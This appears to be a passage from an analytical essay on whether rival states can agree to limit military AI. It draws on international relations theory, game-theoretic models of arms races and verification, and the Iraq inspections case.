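None of these makes a state aggressive by itself, but together, he argues, they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals. He adds that military agreements carry a special risk of cheating, because the balance of power can shift quickly and the cheat may win decisively before the victim catches up. This risk seems high for military AI, because a government could load forbidden software into weapons without changing how they look.

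In the best-known liberal reply, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) accept that relative gains matter but argue that when they matter depends on the number of major powers and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. They rely partly on Duncan Snidal (1991), who found that relative gains have little effect on cooperation if the shared gains are large or if more than two states are involved. If a state has several rivals and refuses every deal in which a partner gains slightly more, it will fall behind the states that make deals with each other.

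Keohane and Martin also think international institutions can ease the problem by reporting what each side gains. Realists tell states to assume the worst because states lack information, so realists should value anything that supplies it.

This reply is weaker for military AI than for trade. If only the United States and China can build the most advanced systems, as Kissinger and Allison believed in 2023, this is close to the two-state case, in which relative gains matter most. Published models have since allowed more states to compete, but mostly below the frontier. And if AI helps attackers more than defenders, for example by exposing hidden missiles, a small lead could be dangerous.

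A large shared gain makes agreement easier. Avoiding an accidental nuclear war would be worth so much to both sides that a difference of a few billion dollars between them hardly matters. Fear of relative gains is therefore a strong objection to broad limits on military AI but a weak one to a rule about nuclear launch.

In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok makes the more basic criticism that Mearsheimer's theory implicitly treats national survival as an absolute goal. Governments weigh goals against each other. They routinely accept slightly more military risk to spend money on pensions, and could likewise accept a slightly unequal treaty.

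### Is arms control possible only where nobody needs it?

The strategist Colin Gray made the realist case in *House of Cards* (1992). He described an arms control paradox, in which the states most eager to fight each other are the least willing to accept serious limits on their weapons. On this view, agreements are possible only between states that have little need for them. The United States, for example, needs no arms treaty with Britain or France.

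In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present. He argues that China and Russia want to replace the existing international order, so they have no use for agreements meant to stabilise it. He still favours talking to both, as long as nobody expects the talks to produce a treaty.

Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials hoped that if both countries stayed open to attack, the Soviet Union would see less need for large offensive forces. But its greatest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Trachtenberg works, also argues that officials in Washington who believe negotiation itself improves relations become reluctant to act when the other side cheats, because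 a confrontation might end the process.

The superpowers signed agreements while they were enemies, which is a problem for Gray's paradox. Mearsheimer himself cites them as evidence that rivals can cooperate when a deal roughly matches the balance of power and addresses the fear of cheating. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Gray's defenders can fairly answer that this ban was militarily unimportant, since testing continued underground. But if they treat every agreement between enemies as unimportant because enemies agreed to it, no evidence could count against the paradox.

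Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who shaped American thinking on arms control in the 1960s, said that it should make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) contrasts this view with Gray's. Enemies can share these aims, since two governments that would each like to defeat the other can still both prefer not to fight by accident.

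Gray's claim is more plausible as a matter of degree. The more hostile rivals are, the fewer limits they will accept, and the limits they still accept tend to do little to weaken them militarily. The paradox is a good argument against expecting a treaty to turn enemies into friends, but a poor one against a narrow rule that both enemies want.

### Who pays for war?

Rulers and citizens can have different interests in war, though the argument so far has treated each state as having a single set. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who have to consent to a war will hesitate, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. He argued that a ruler who treats the state as his own property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, so he can start a war for trivial reasons, as if it were a kind of pleasure party.

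The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli turned this idea into a model in *Political Bias and War* (2007). Two countries have wealth *w* and *v*. War destroys a fraction *C* of each country's wealth, and the winner then takes a fraction *G* of what the loser had. The leader of the first country expects to win with probability *p*. The leader's political bias, *B*, is the leader's share of the spoils divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 has the same stake as the country as a whole. For a leader with any bias, war pays when

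*B* × *p* × *G* × *v* > *C* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *G* × *w*

The left side is the expected spoils, weighted by the leader's bias. The right side is the damage of war plus the expected loss from defeat. If the countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, the condition simplifies to *B* > 1 + 2*C*/*G*. For example, if war destroys 10 percent of each country's wealth and the winner takes 20 percent of the loser's, a leader expects to gain from war only if their bias is above 2.

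An unbiased leader never gains from war between equal countries, because fighting destroys wealth that they could have kept. When the countries are unequal, one unbiased leader may still want to fight, but Jackson and Morelli show that some payment between the countries can prevent the war, provided both stick to the deal. If the leaders are biased, there may be no payment that prevents war.

The model measures wealth, but the same reasoning applies to lives. If machines replaced soldiers and reduced the losses from war from 10 percent to 2 percent, the bias required for war would fall from 2 to 1.2. A leader only slightly sheltered from those losses would then be willing to fight.

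Much of history supports Kant. In a survey of wars from ancient Rome to Gaza for New Left Review, the sociologist Michael Mann finds that few rulers risked their own lives in battle and few abandoned a campaign for fear of heavy losses. Taxes restrained rulers more, because tax increases were unpopular and could provoke rebellion. Mann doubts that recent failures will make American leaders cautious for long, because they have shifted the risk of death onto enemy soldiers, civilians and hired contractors. But he disagrees with Kant about elected governments. He says representative democracies have been no less likely to go to war than other states once colonial wars are included.

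Experiments can test one part of this argument, whether people support force more readily when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk. For *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke described possible military operations to Americans and varied details such as the kind of force that would carry them out. They concluded that drones affect support in important but nuanced ways. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less willing to support a war if it meant conscription.

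Polls during real conflicts point the same way. In February 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of Americans approved of the US military campaign against Islamic State, then fought largely from the air. Only 47 percent favoured sending ground troops.

None of this evidence measures the effect of AI itself. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so replacing the pilot with software may change public support very little. People in an experiment are also judging an imaginary operation, before hearing about the civilians it killed or the money it cost. As Mann points out, the public rarely decides on war. Legislators tend to approve what the executive has already chosen, and public support usually rises in the first weeks of a war.

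A stronger reason for doubt is that machines save soldiers' lives mainly when one side has far better machines than the other. Russia and Ukraine are using more drones than were used in any earlier war, and the drones kill large numbers of soldiers on both sides.

Using machines instead of people can also make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due to begin, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has found the same pattern in war games, where players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Machines may therefore make governments more willing to begin small operations but less likely to escalate when they lose equipment. It is unclear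 whether the combination means more or fewer deaths.

AI may also put some rulers in more danger than the rulers Kant described. American and Israeli forces killed Ali Khamenei in the first 24 hours of a campaign that relied on Maven. A leader who expects to be among the first targets has a strong personal reason to avoid war, or at least to limit the software used to find people. This applies mainly to leaders whose enemies have better intelligence and control the air.

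Agreeing to limits can also hurt leaders politically. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that negotiated limits become impossible when leaders expect compromise with an adversary to hurt them more at home than it helps them. Its main example is the United States, where partisan conflict makes it unlikely that most elected officials would support any agreement that China or Russia would accept. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, this is a bias against signing, which a leader can have without wanting war.

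### Do leaders misjudge their chances?

A leader who expects a quick victory has little interest in limits on the weapons that will bring it. Mann argues that such expectations are usually wrong. He averages four quantitative studies and finds that the side that starts a war wins about half the time. About half of those victories came against much weaker opponents. If aggressors always beat much weaker opponents, they won only about a third of their other wars.

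In his historical cases, those who started wars often fared worse than the average. The first emperor of China's Song dynasty probed his enemies carefully before he attacked, but his successors began six offensive wars and won one. In 19th-century Latin America, countries that started wars won two, lost six and fought five to damaging stalemates. All eight leaders who started wars there lost office as a result. In the First World War, the rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and the Ottoman Empire brought down their own monarchies.

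Mann blames leaders' bad decisions on a mixture of overconfidence, fear and failure to understand the enemy. Leaders confuse believing they ought to win with believing they will. He also cites a study of 26 twentieth-century wars, which attributed bad decisions mainly to honour, status and revenge.

Some of his judgments are too sweeping. He writes that, apart from the Cold War, the United States has failed to achieve its objectives in any significant war since 1945, but in the 1991 war against Iraq it achieved its stated aim of driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

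More importantly, a success rate of one half does not show that leaders are irrational. A state that is sure to lose will often give way without fighting, so many of the disputes that become wars are ones whose outcome was uncertain. Even leaders who judged their chances perfectly would lose many of these wars.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how calculating leaders can end up fighting. He began with the puzzle that, because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40.

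The two sides may be unable to settle if they overestimate their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 65 percent chance and expects war to cost it 10, each expects to get 55 from war, and they cannot divide 100 into two shares of 55. In general, no division is acceptable to both once their combined overestimate is larger than their combined costs. Here, that happens if each overestimates its chances by more than 10 percentage points.

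Now suppose machines cut the cost of war from 10 to 2 points for each side. An overestimate of just over 2 points by each side is then enough. The same amount of overconfidence is therefore more dangerous when war costs less.

Fearon then asked why rational leaders do not share what they know and correct their estimates. He answered that each has private information and a reason to mislead the other. A state will exaggerate its strength if it wants a better settlement and hide it if it plans a surprise. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan, and Japan could not easily correct them without giving away advantages it meant to use.

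AI may make this problem worse. Satellite images can reveal how many tanks a rival has, but not how well the software inside them works, and a government that demonstrated its best software would help its rival prepare. Better analysis could improve a leader's estimates, but only if the leader took it into account.

Another of Fearon's explanations for war doesn't depend on either side making a mistake. A state whose rival is growing stronger may know that the rival would accept a fair settlement today. But it cannot trust the rival to honour that settlement after the balance of power has shifted, so it may prefer to fight now. Fearon called this a commitment problem. It is very close to what Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie describe, a government's fear that a rival's AI will leave it helpless.

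The disagreement between Mann and Fearon affects how much inspections could do to prevent war. If wars start mainly because of secrecy, inspections and exchanges of information should prevent some of them. If they start mainly because of pride and contempt for the enemy, leaders will explain away whatever the inspectors report. The study of 26 wars supports Mann, but motives are hard to classify, since leaders who talk about honour may also have made strategic calculations. Secrecy and pride probably both played a part in many wars. Whichever causes the overconfidence, a leader who knows this history has a reason to want limits before a crisis begins.

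### Wanting war, tolerating its risk, or seeing no way out

Leaders can refuse limits for different reasons, so different things might change their minds. Some want war, or at least want things they can get only by war. Mann lists greed, status and the enjoyment of dominating others among rulers' motives. A treaty offers such leaders little except a chance to restrict the other side, and the best response is probably to make an attack look hopeless.

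Leaders who do not want war but tolerate its risk are probably more common. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers show little interest in arms control because they see little harm in having no agreement. The nuclear danger became vivid only with the Cuban missile crisis, and each further year without nuclear use makes it harder to take seriously. Leaders also worry that eagerness looks like weakness. If Washington says how much it values a hotline with Beijing, China can show resolve by not answering it.

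A frightening crisis might change such a leader's mind, but Weisiger says it is unclear whether the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. A crisis that ended well for the side making threats could also encourage it to make more.

Other leaders would prefer limits but see no safe way to reach them, so arming can be the right choice. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, distinguishes arms build-ups that a state's security environment requires from those that leave it worse off than an available alternative.

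Jervis (1978) argues that leaders in this position are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm, when defence is stronger than attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. The last condition is hard to meet with military AI, because the same software can find targets for an invader or for the country under invasion. Even so, leaders who see no way out are the most promising partners for an agreement, since a limit they could verify would give them what they already want.

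In practice it is hard to tell which kind of leader one is facing. Trachtenberg treats the governments of Russia and China as committed to overturning the international order. Mann gives a more mixed account of Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, attributing it to an understandable fear of NATO's expansion but also to a sense of lost grandeur, overconfidence after easy victories, falling support at home and contempt for Ukrainians. The same leader can be both fearful and ambitious, and the balance can change with events.

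A rival's response to a proposed limit that both sides could check would give some evidence of its leader's motives. But a leader who wants war might sign and cheat, and one who merely tolerates the risk of war might refuse in the hope of better terms. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that a leader wants to fight.

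## When does it pay rivals to limit weapons?

The security dilemma can lead two governments to arm against each other even if both want only safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them, but that they often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

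Whether rivals can agree to limit weapons depends on what each would get if both held back, both armed, or only one armed. Simple game-theory models with invented numbers can show which of these payoffs matter most.

### Why a single round ends in arming

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money without gaining an advantage, but would still be much better off than if Russia alone had built. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

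Suppose that two rivals face a similar choice about a weapon, and that each year brings a state the following payoff, in points that combine security and money:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State arms | 5 | 2 |

A state gets 5 by arming and 3 by showing restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 2 by arming and 0 by showing restraint if its rival arms. Arming is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both arm and get 2, though both would get 3 by showing restraint. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't change this, because each would gain by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it.

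Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, a common model of arms races. Both sides arm in its only equilibrium, the outcome where neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

### What changes when the game repeats

Real rivals face each other year after year, so cheating today can leave them worse off later. Suppose both agree to restrain themselves, and both will arm permanently once either discovers that the other has cheated. Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat in any one year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, and that a victim cannot tell from its own payoff that the rival has cheated, since governments do not directly observe how secure they are.

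With this discount factor, one point every year forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points today. Permanent restraint is therefore worth 30, and permanent arming by both is worth 20. Discounted by one more year, these are worth 27 and 18.

A state that cheats for one year gets 5 immediately. With probability *q* the rival finds out, and the future is worth 18. Otherwise the agreement survives, and the future is worth 27. The total is

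5 + 18*q* + 27(1 − *q*) = 32 − 9*q*

Restraint holds if it is worth at least as much as cheating once, so 30 ≥ 32 − 9*q*, which means *q* ≥ 2/9, or about 22 percent. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until the rival catches it. Its expected total is (5 + 18*q*) / (0.1 + 0.9*q*), which also equals 30 when *q* is 2/9.

Even a fairly low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. A state that cheats gains 2 points now, but if caught it loses 9, because it loses a point every year from then on.

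The required detection rate rises quickly with the gain from cheating. If arming alone yields *T*, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (*T* − 3) / 9. When *T* is 10, the rival must have a 78 percent chance (7/9) of catching a cheat. When *T* is 12, detection must be certain. Above 12, no detection rate is enough, because a state gains more from a single year of cheating than it could ever lose by being caught. Any weapon that could decide a war within a year poses this problem.

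One remedy, which Jervis recommends, is to break a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that there is less to gain from cheating on each. If two states disarm in stages, so that a state gains 5 instead of 10 from a year's cheating, the required detection rate falls from 78 to 22 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning in looking for the type of agreement on AI development under which defecting first would least increase a state's chance of winning the race.

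The 22 percent figure also depends on how much the two sides value future payoffs and how long they would arm after a violation. With a discount factor of 0.8, which might describe a leader who expects to leave office soon, the required detection rate rises to 50 percent. Below a discount factor of two-thirds, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. The threat to arm permanently may also be hard to believe, since both sides would be better off returning to restraint. If they do so after five years of arming, a cheater who is caught loses only 3.7 points, and the required detection rate is 54 percent.

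False alarms also do damage, because they can end agreements that both sides are keeping. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm ends the deal, restraint is worth less, and the required detection rate rises to 37 percent. Too many false alarms can therefore be nearly as harmful as missed cheating.

Good enough detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to arm every year, each does best to arm as well.

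### When arming endangers both sides

In the game so far, arming hurts only the rival. Now suppose that it can also cause an accident, such as an unintended war, that costs each side 50 points. The yearly chance of an accident is 5 percent if one side arms and 8 percent if both do. The expected cost to each state is then 2.5 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Subtracting these from the original payoffs gives:

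| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | −2.5 |
| State arms | 2.5 | −2 |

A state now does better by showing restraint than by arming if its rival also shows restraint, even in a single round where cheating would go undetected. If the rival arms, the state still does better by arming, because it loses 2 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both equilibria.

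Jervis compares this kind of situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

Each side now needs confidence in the other. Restraint is worth half a point more than arming if the rival also restrains itself and half a point less if the rival arms, so it is the better choice only if the rival is more likely than not to restrain itself. If a state thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is an aggressor who will arm whatever happens, it will arm too. If the rival knows this, it will also arm, even if neither is an aggressor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) show in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that enough mistrust on either side makes conflict the only equilibrium in games of this type.

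Inspections therefore serve a different purpose here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They only need to reassure each side that the other is restraining itself. A state can also earn trust by making a concession that an aggressor would lose too much by making.

Governments often misjudge whom to trust. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A government that reasons this way will see a rival that arms out of fear as an aggressor. Jervis also describes how British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

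The size of the accident determines which game the rivals are playing. If each side loses less than 40 points in an accident, arming alone yields more than mutual restraint, and the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 40 and about 67, the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to show restraint. Above that, restraint is best whatever the rival does, because the extra 3 percent risk of an accident from arming in reply outweighs the 2 points gained.

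A shared danger can also make matters worse. Suppose an accident can happen only when both sides arm. A state again gets 5 if it arms alone and 0 if it alone holds back, but each gets −2 if both arm. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to arm if it expects the other to back down. As Jervis notes, each then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. A shared danger encourages restraint only if a state would also face much of that danger when it arms alone.

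Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, has the structure of a stag hunt. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then a rival might attack before it was finished, its developers might lose control of something able to defeat a superpower, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. The argument is persuasive if one accepts all of its assumptions, but a leader who believes in the military advantage, expects to keep control, and doubts that the rival would attack still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

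Concern about relative gains can have the same effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state that values its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's, and concludes that competition pushes both sides to neglect safety. In the shared-accident game, a small fraction is enough to undo mutual restraint. If a state counts each point its rival gains as a loss of a tenth of a point, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 to it. Arming alone is worth 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, since the rival ends up with −2.5. Mutual restraint could withstand stronger rivalry if the accident were larger. If the accident did 100 points of damage, restraint would remain stable until a state counted each point of its rival's gain as a loss of 0.375.

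### What inspectors might learn

None of these games gave inspections a downside. In reality, their main downside may be that they expose secrets, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) base a theory of arms control on this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They point out that a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, so the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limits. States must also have some reason to keep inspectors out.

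In the model, a monitoring state, A, and an arming state, B, dispute something worth 1 point in each period. A either offers B a share or acts against B at some loss to itself, such as by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arming. Everyone can see if the investment succeeds, and A may detect the attempt even if it fails. Without a deal, B arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or more weapons.

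In a deal without inspections, A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible if and only if

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × (*W* − *V*) − *k*

The terms have the following meanings:

- *δ* is the discount factor.
- *λ* is the chance that B's investment succeeds within one period.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment that failed. The whole bracket is therefore the chance that B's cheating comes to light in one way or the other.
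- *S* is the surplus, the value that the two sides save by avoiding the costs of arming or conflict. It is also the largest reward A can offer B for complying, since A would do better to end the deal than to pay more.
- *W* is what B could get from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what it gets if A catches it and the deal ends.
- *k* is the cost of the investment.

The left side is what B risks by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *S* is 1, *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, and the new weapons would improve B's position by 6. The right side is then 0.44 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81*τ*, so A must detect at least 43 percent of failed attempts.

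A deal is harder to reach if B can arm quickly or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. It is also harder if the weapon resembles civilian technology, which lowers *τ*. For example, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance.

Inspections raise the chance of detecting cheating, but inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, a deal with inspections has to meet two requirements. When state A inspects state B, A must see enough to deter B from cheating, but must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Formally, what A could get by exploiting B's openness, plus what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, must not exceed the total value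 available. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

If monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, it would automatically meet the security requirement. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would notice any cheating at once and respond as it would without a deal. B would gain nothing by cheating, A would risk nothing by agreeing, and both would avoid the costs of arming and conflict. Monitoring would not have to be perfect, because B strictly prefers the deal to no deal and would lose its benefits if caught cheating.

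This seems to contradict the repeated game, in which no detection rate was enough once the payoff from arming alone exceeded 12. The results differ because a cheat in the repeated game had a full year's advantage before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman say that their result holds even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, but their proof assumes that B can achieve little in any one period before A looks again. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but much less so for software that a government could install on thousands of drones in a day.

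The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* adds that B refuses inspections because openness would weaken it in a fight, not because it wants to hide its intention to arm. Without a deal, A already expects B to arm. Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence that a state is hiding a plan to arm.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, bombed it, encouraged rebellion there and finally invaded in 2003, largely to end its pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and proved it, avoiding the war. Coe and Vaynman use their theory to explain why this did not happen.

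A deal without inspections was not feasible. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War and still had the scientists to try again, so it had a strong temptation to cheat. American intelligence was also poor. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. When American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on assumption.

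Inspections intrusive enough to show whether Iraq was hiding weapons work could also have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies kill him. The United States was supporting coup plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide such work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him alive.

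In recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces later captured, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide. Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman rely on for much of this case, found ample evidence against the common alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, and no evidence for it.

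The case shows convincingly that fear of espionage shaped Iraq's obstruction, but it is weaker evidence that this fear caused the war. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. But in the early 1990s Iraq was hiding weapons work, so it had two reasons to obstruct inspectors. A US government that wanted Saddam gone might also have invaded even with proof that he had disarmed. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began four months later.

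In principle, a third party could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to do this, but the CIA infiltrated them, which shows why a state might not trust a third party. Coe and Vaynman also find evidence of the trade-off in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War.

### More than two rivals, and unequal ones

When both sides can arm, each has to be able to admit the other's inspectors without too much risk to its own security. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article extends the model to this case and finds that no deal is possible if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for even one side.

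Restraint is harder with more rivals. In the shared-accident game, a state will hold back if it is at least 50 percent confident that its rivals will too, so 90 percent confidence in a single rival is enough. But each of the nine nuclear-armed states has eight potential rivals. Suppose one state's arming is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. If a state is 90 percent confident in each of the others, and their choices are independent, the chance that all eight hold back is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent, which is too low. Jervis argues that the security dilemma has no solution if each state fears that many others would join an attack on it, but that states can relax if they expect allies to help them.

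This favours agreements among the few states that matter most. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. They would not limit AI itself, because checking such a limit would expose too many military and commercial secrets. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments paid more for compliant products or shut out the rest. The proposal addresses the right problem, but armed forces would have to give up the convenience of using civilian technology, and states outside the cartel would not have to follow its rules.

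Limits are also harder to agree on and sustain when one rival is stronger. Suppose that mutual arming is worth 4 points a year to the stronger rival and 1 to the weaker one, with the other payoffs as in the original game. The stronger side now prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, which gives it only 3. Restraint still gives the two sides a higher total, 6 points instead of 5, so the weaker side could secure an agreement by giving up between 1 and 2 points a year. It might, for example, accept a treaty that left its rival with more weapons. If it gives up 1.5, each side gains half a point a year from the agreement, half as much as equal rivals would. A cheat who is discovered then loses half as much, and the required detection rate doubles to 44 percent.

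The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) suspects China of wanting limits on AI because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring, though the laggard may welcome it.

But a lead can also make restraint safer for the state that has it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each side gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A side that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1 if it does. A secret advance is therefore not worth trying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent.

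"In time" means before the follower catches up, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that began to cheat after two years would catch up in less than six months. Monitoring therefore has to work faster as the pause goes on, which makes it more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends those 19 months to about 32, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

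If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose. Including that risk would leave even less time.

### What the models leave out

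Most of these games assume that each side knows what the other has seen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop this assumption. Suppose one state restrains itself, but its rival mistakes an exercise for preparation to attack and responds. The first state does not know about the mistake, so it sees the response as unprovoked aggression. A single such error can start a long conflict between two states that both want peace.

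Andrew Kydd's earlier model of a single encounter suggested that such tragedies make up only a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the share can be larger when the game repeats, and that tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as mistakes become very rare. In their model, a mistake that both sides can see does less harm, because cooperation eventually returns. That is a good reason for monitors to report to both governments at once.

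The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker with a fixed standard of proof, but Daley argues that domestic politics helps determine how much uncertainty about a rival's compliance a state will accept. Opponents of a deal can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the deal can't be verified. Satisfying them requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. AI may worsen this problem, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden activity can also extract secrets from the data inspectors collect.

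Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model also leaves out the option of restricting civilian activity to make a military limit easier to check. Two states worried about armed drones could ban civilian drones as well, so that any drone would be a violation. The model doesn't account for what states would lose by giving up the civilian technology, and for AI that loss would be enormous.

Finally, the payoffs are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result. In the shared-accident game, a disaster that takes 35 points from each side leaves the rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one that takes 70 gives each a reason to hold back whatever the other does. No government can measure the danger from military AI precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and two rivals who estimate it differently may be playing different games.

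## Does AI create a danger that rivals share?

Even a government that cares only about itself has a reason to limit a weapon that could cause an accident bad enough for both sides, as in the shared-accident game. Military AI might create such a danger by leaving leaders too little time for diplomacy, giving them bad advice that nobody checks, turning a false alarm into a nuclear exchange, or tempting a state to attack before its rival gets too far ahead.

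### Too little time to talk

Suppose two navies face each other across a strait, and each uses software to choose targets. One side's surveillance drone malfunctions and dives towards the other's destroyer. The destroyer's software classifies the dive as an attack and recommends sinking the ship that controls the drone before that ship can move. An officer with three minutes to decide approves. The other fleet's software detects real missiles and recommends firing at every ship in range, because the fleet may soon lose any missile it has not fired. Within fifteen minutes hundreds of sailors are dead, and the two heads of government have not yet spoken.

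In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers had thirteen days to deliberate. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), their recorded meetings totalled 43 hours. On the first day, many advisers favoured an air strike, and only later did they support a blockade.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warn that today's AI could speed up escalation, flood leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. Too much information would take up leaders' time even if events moved no faster.

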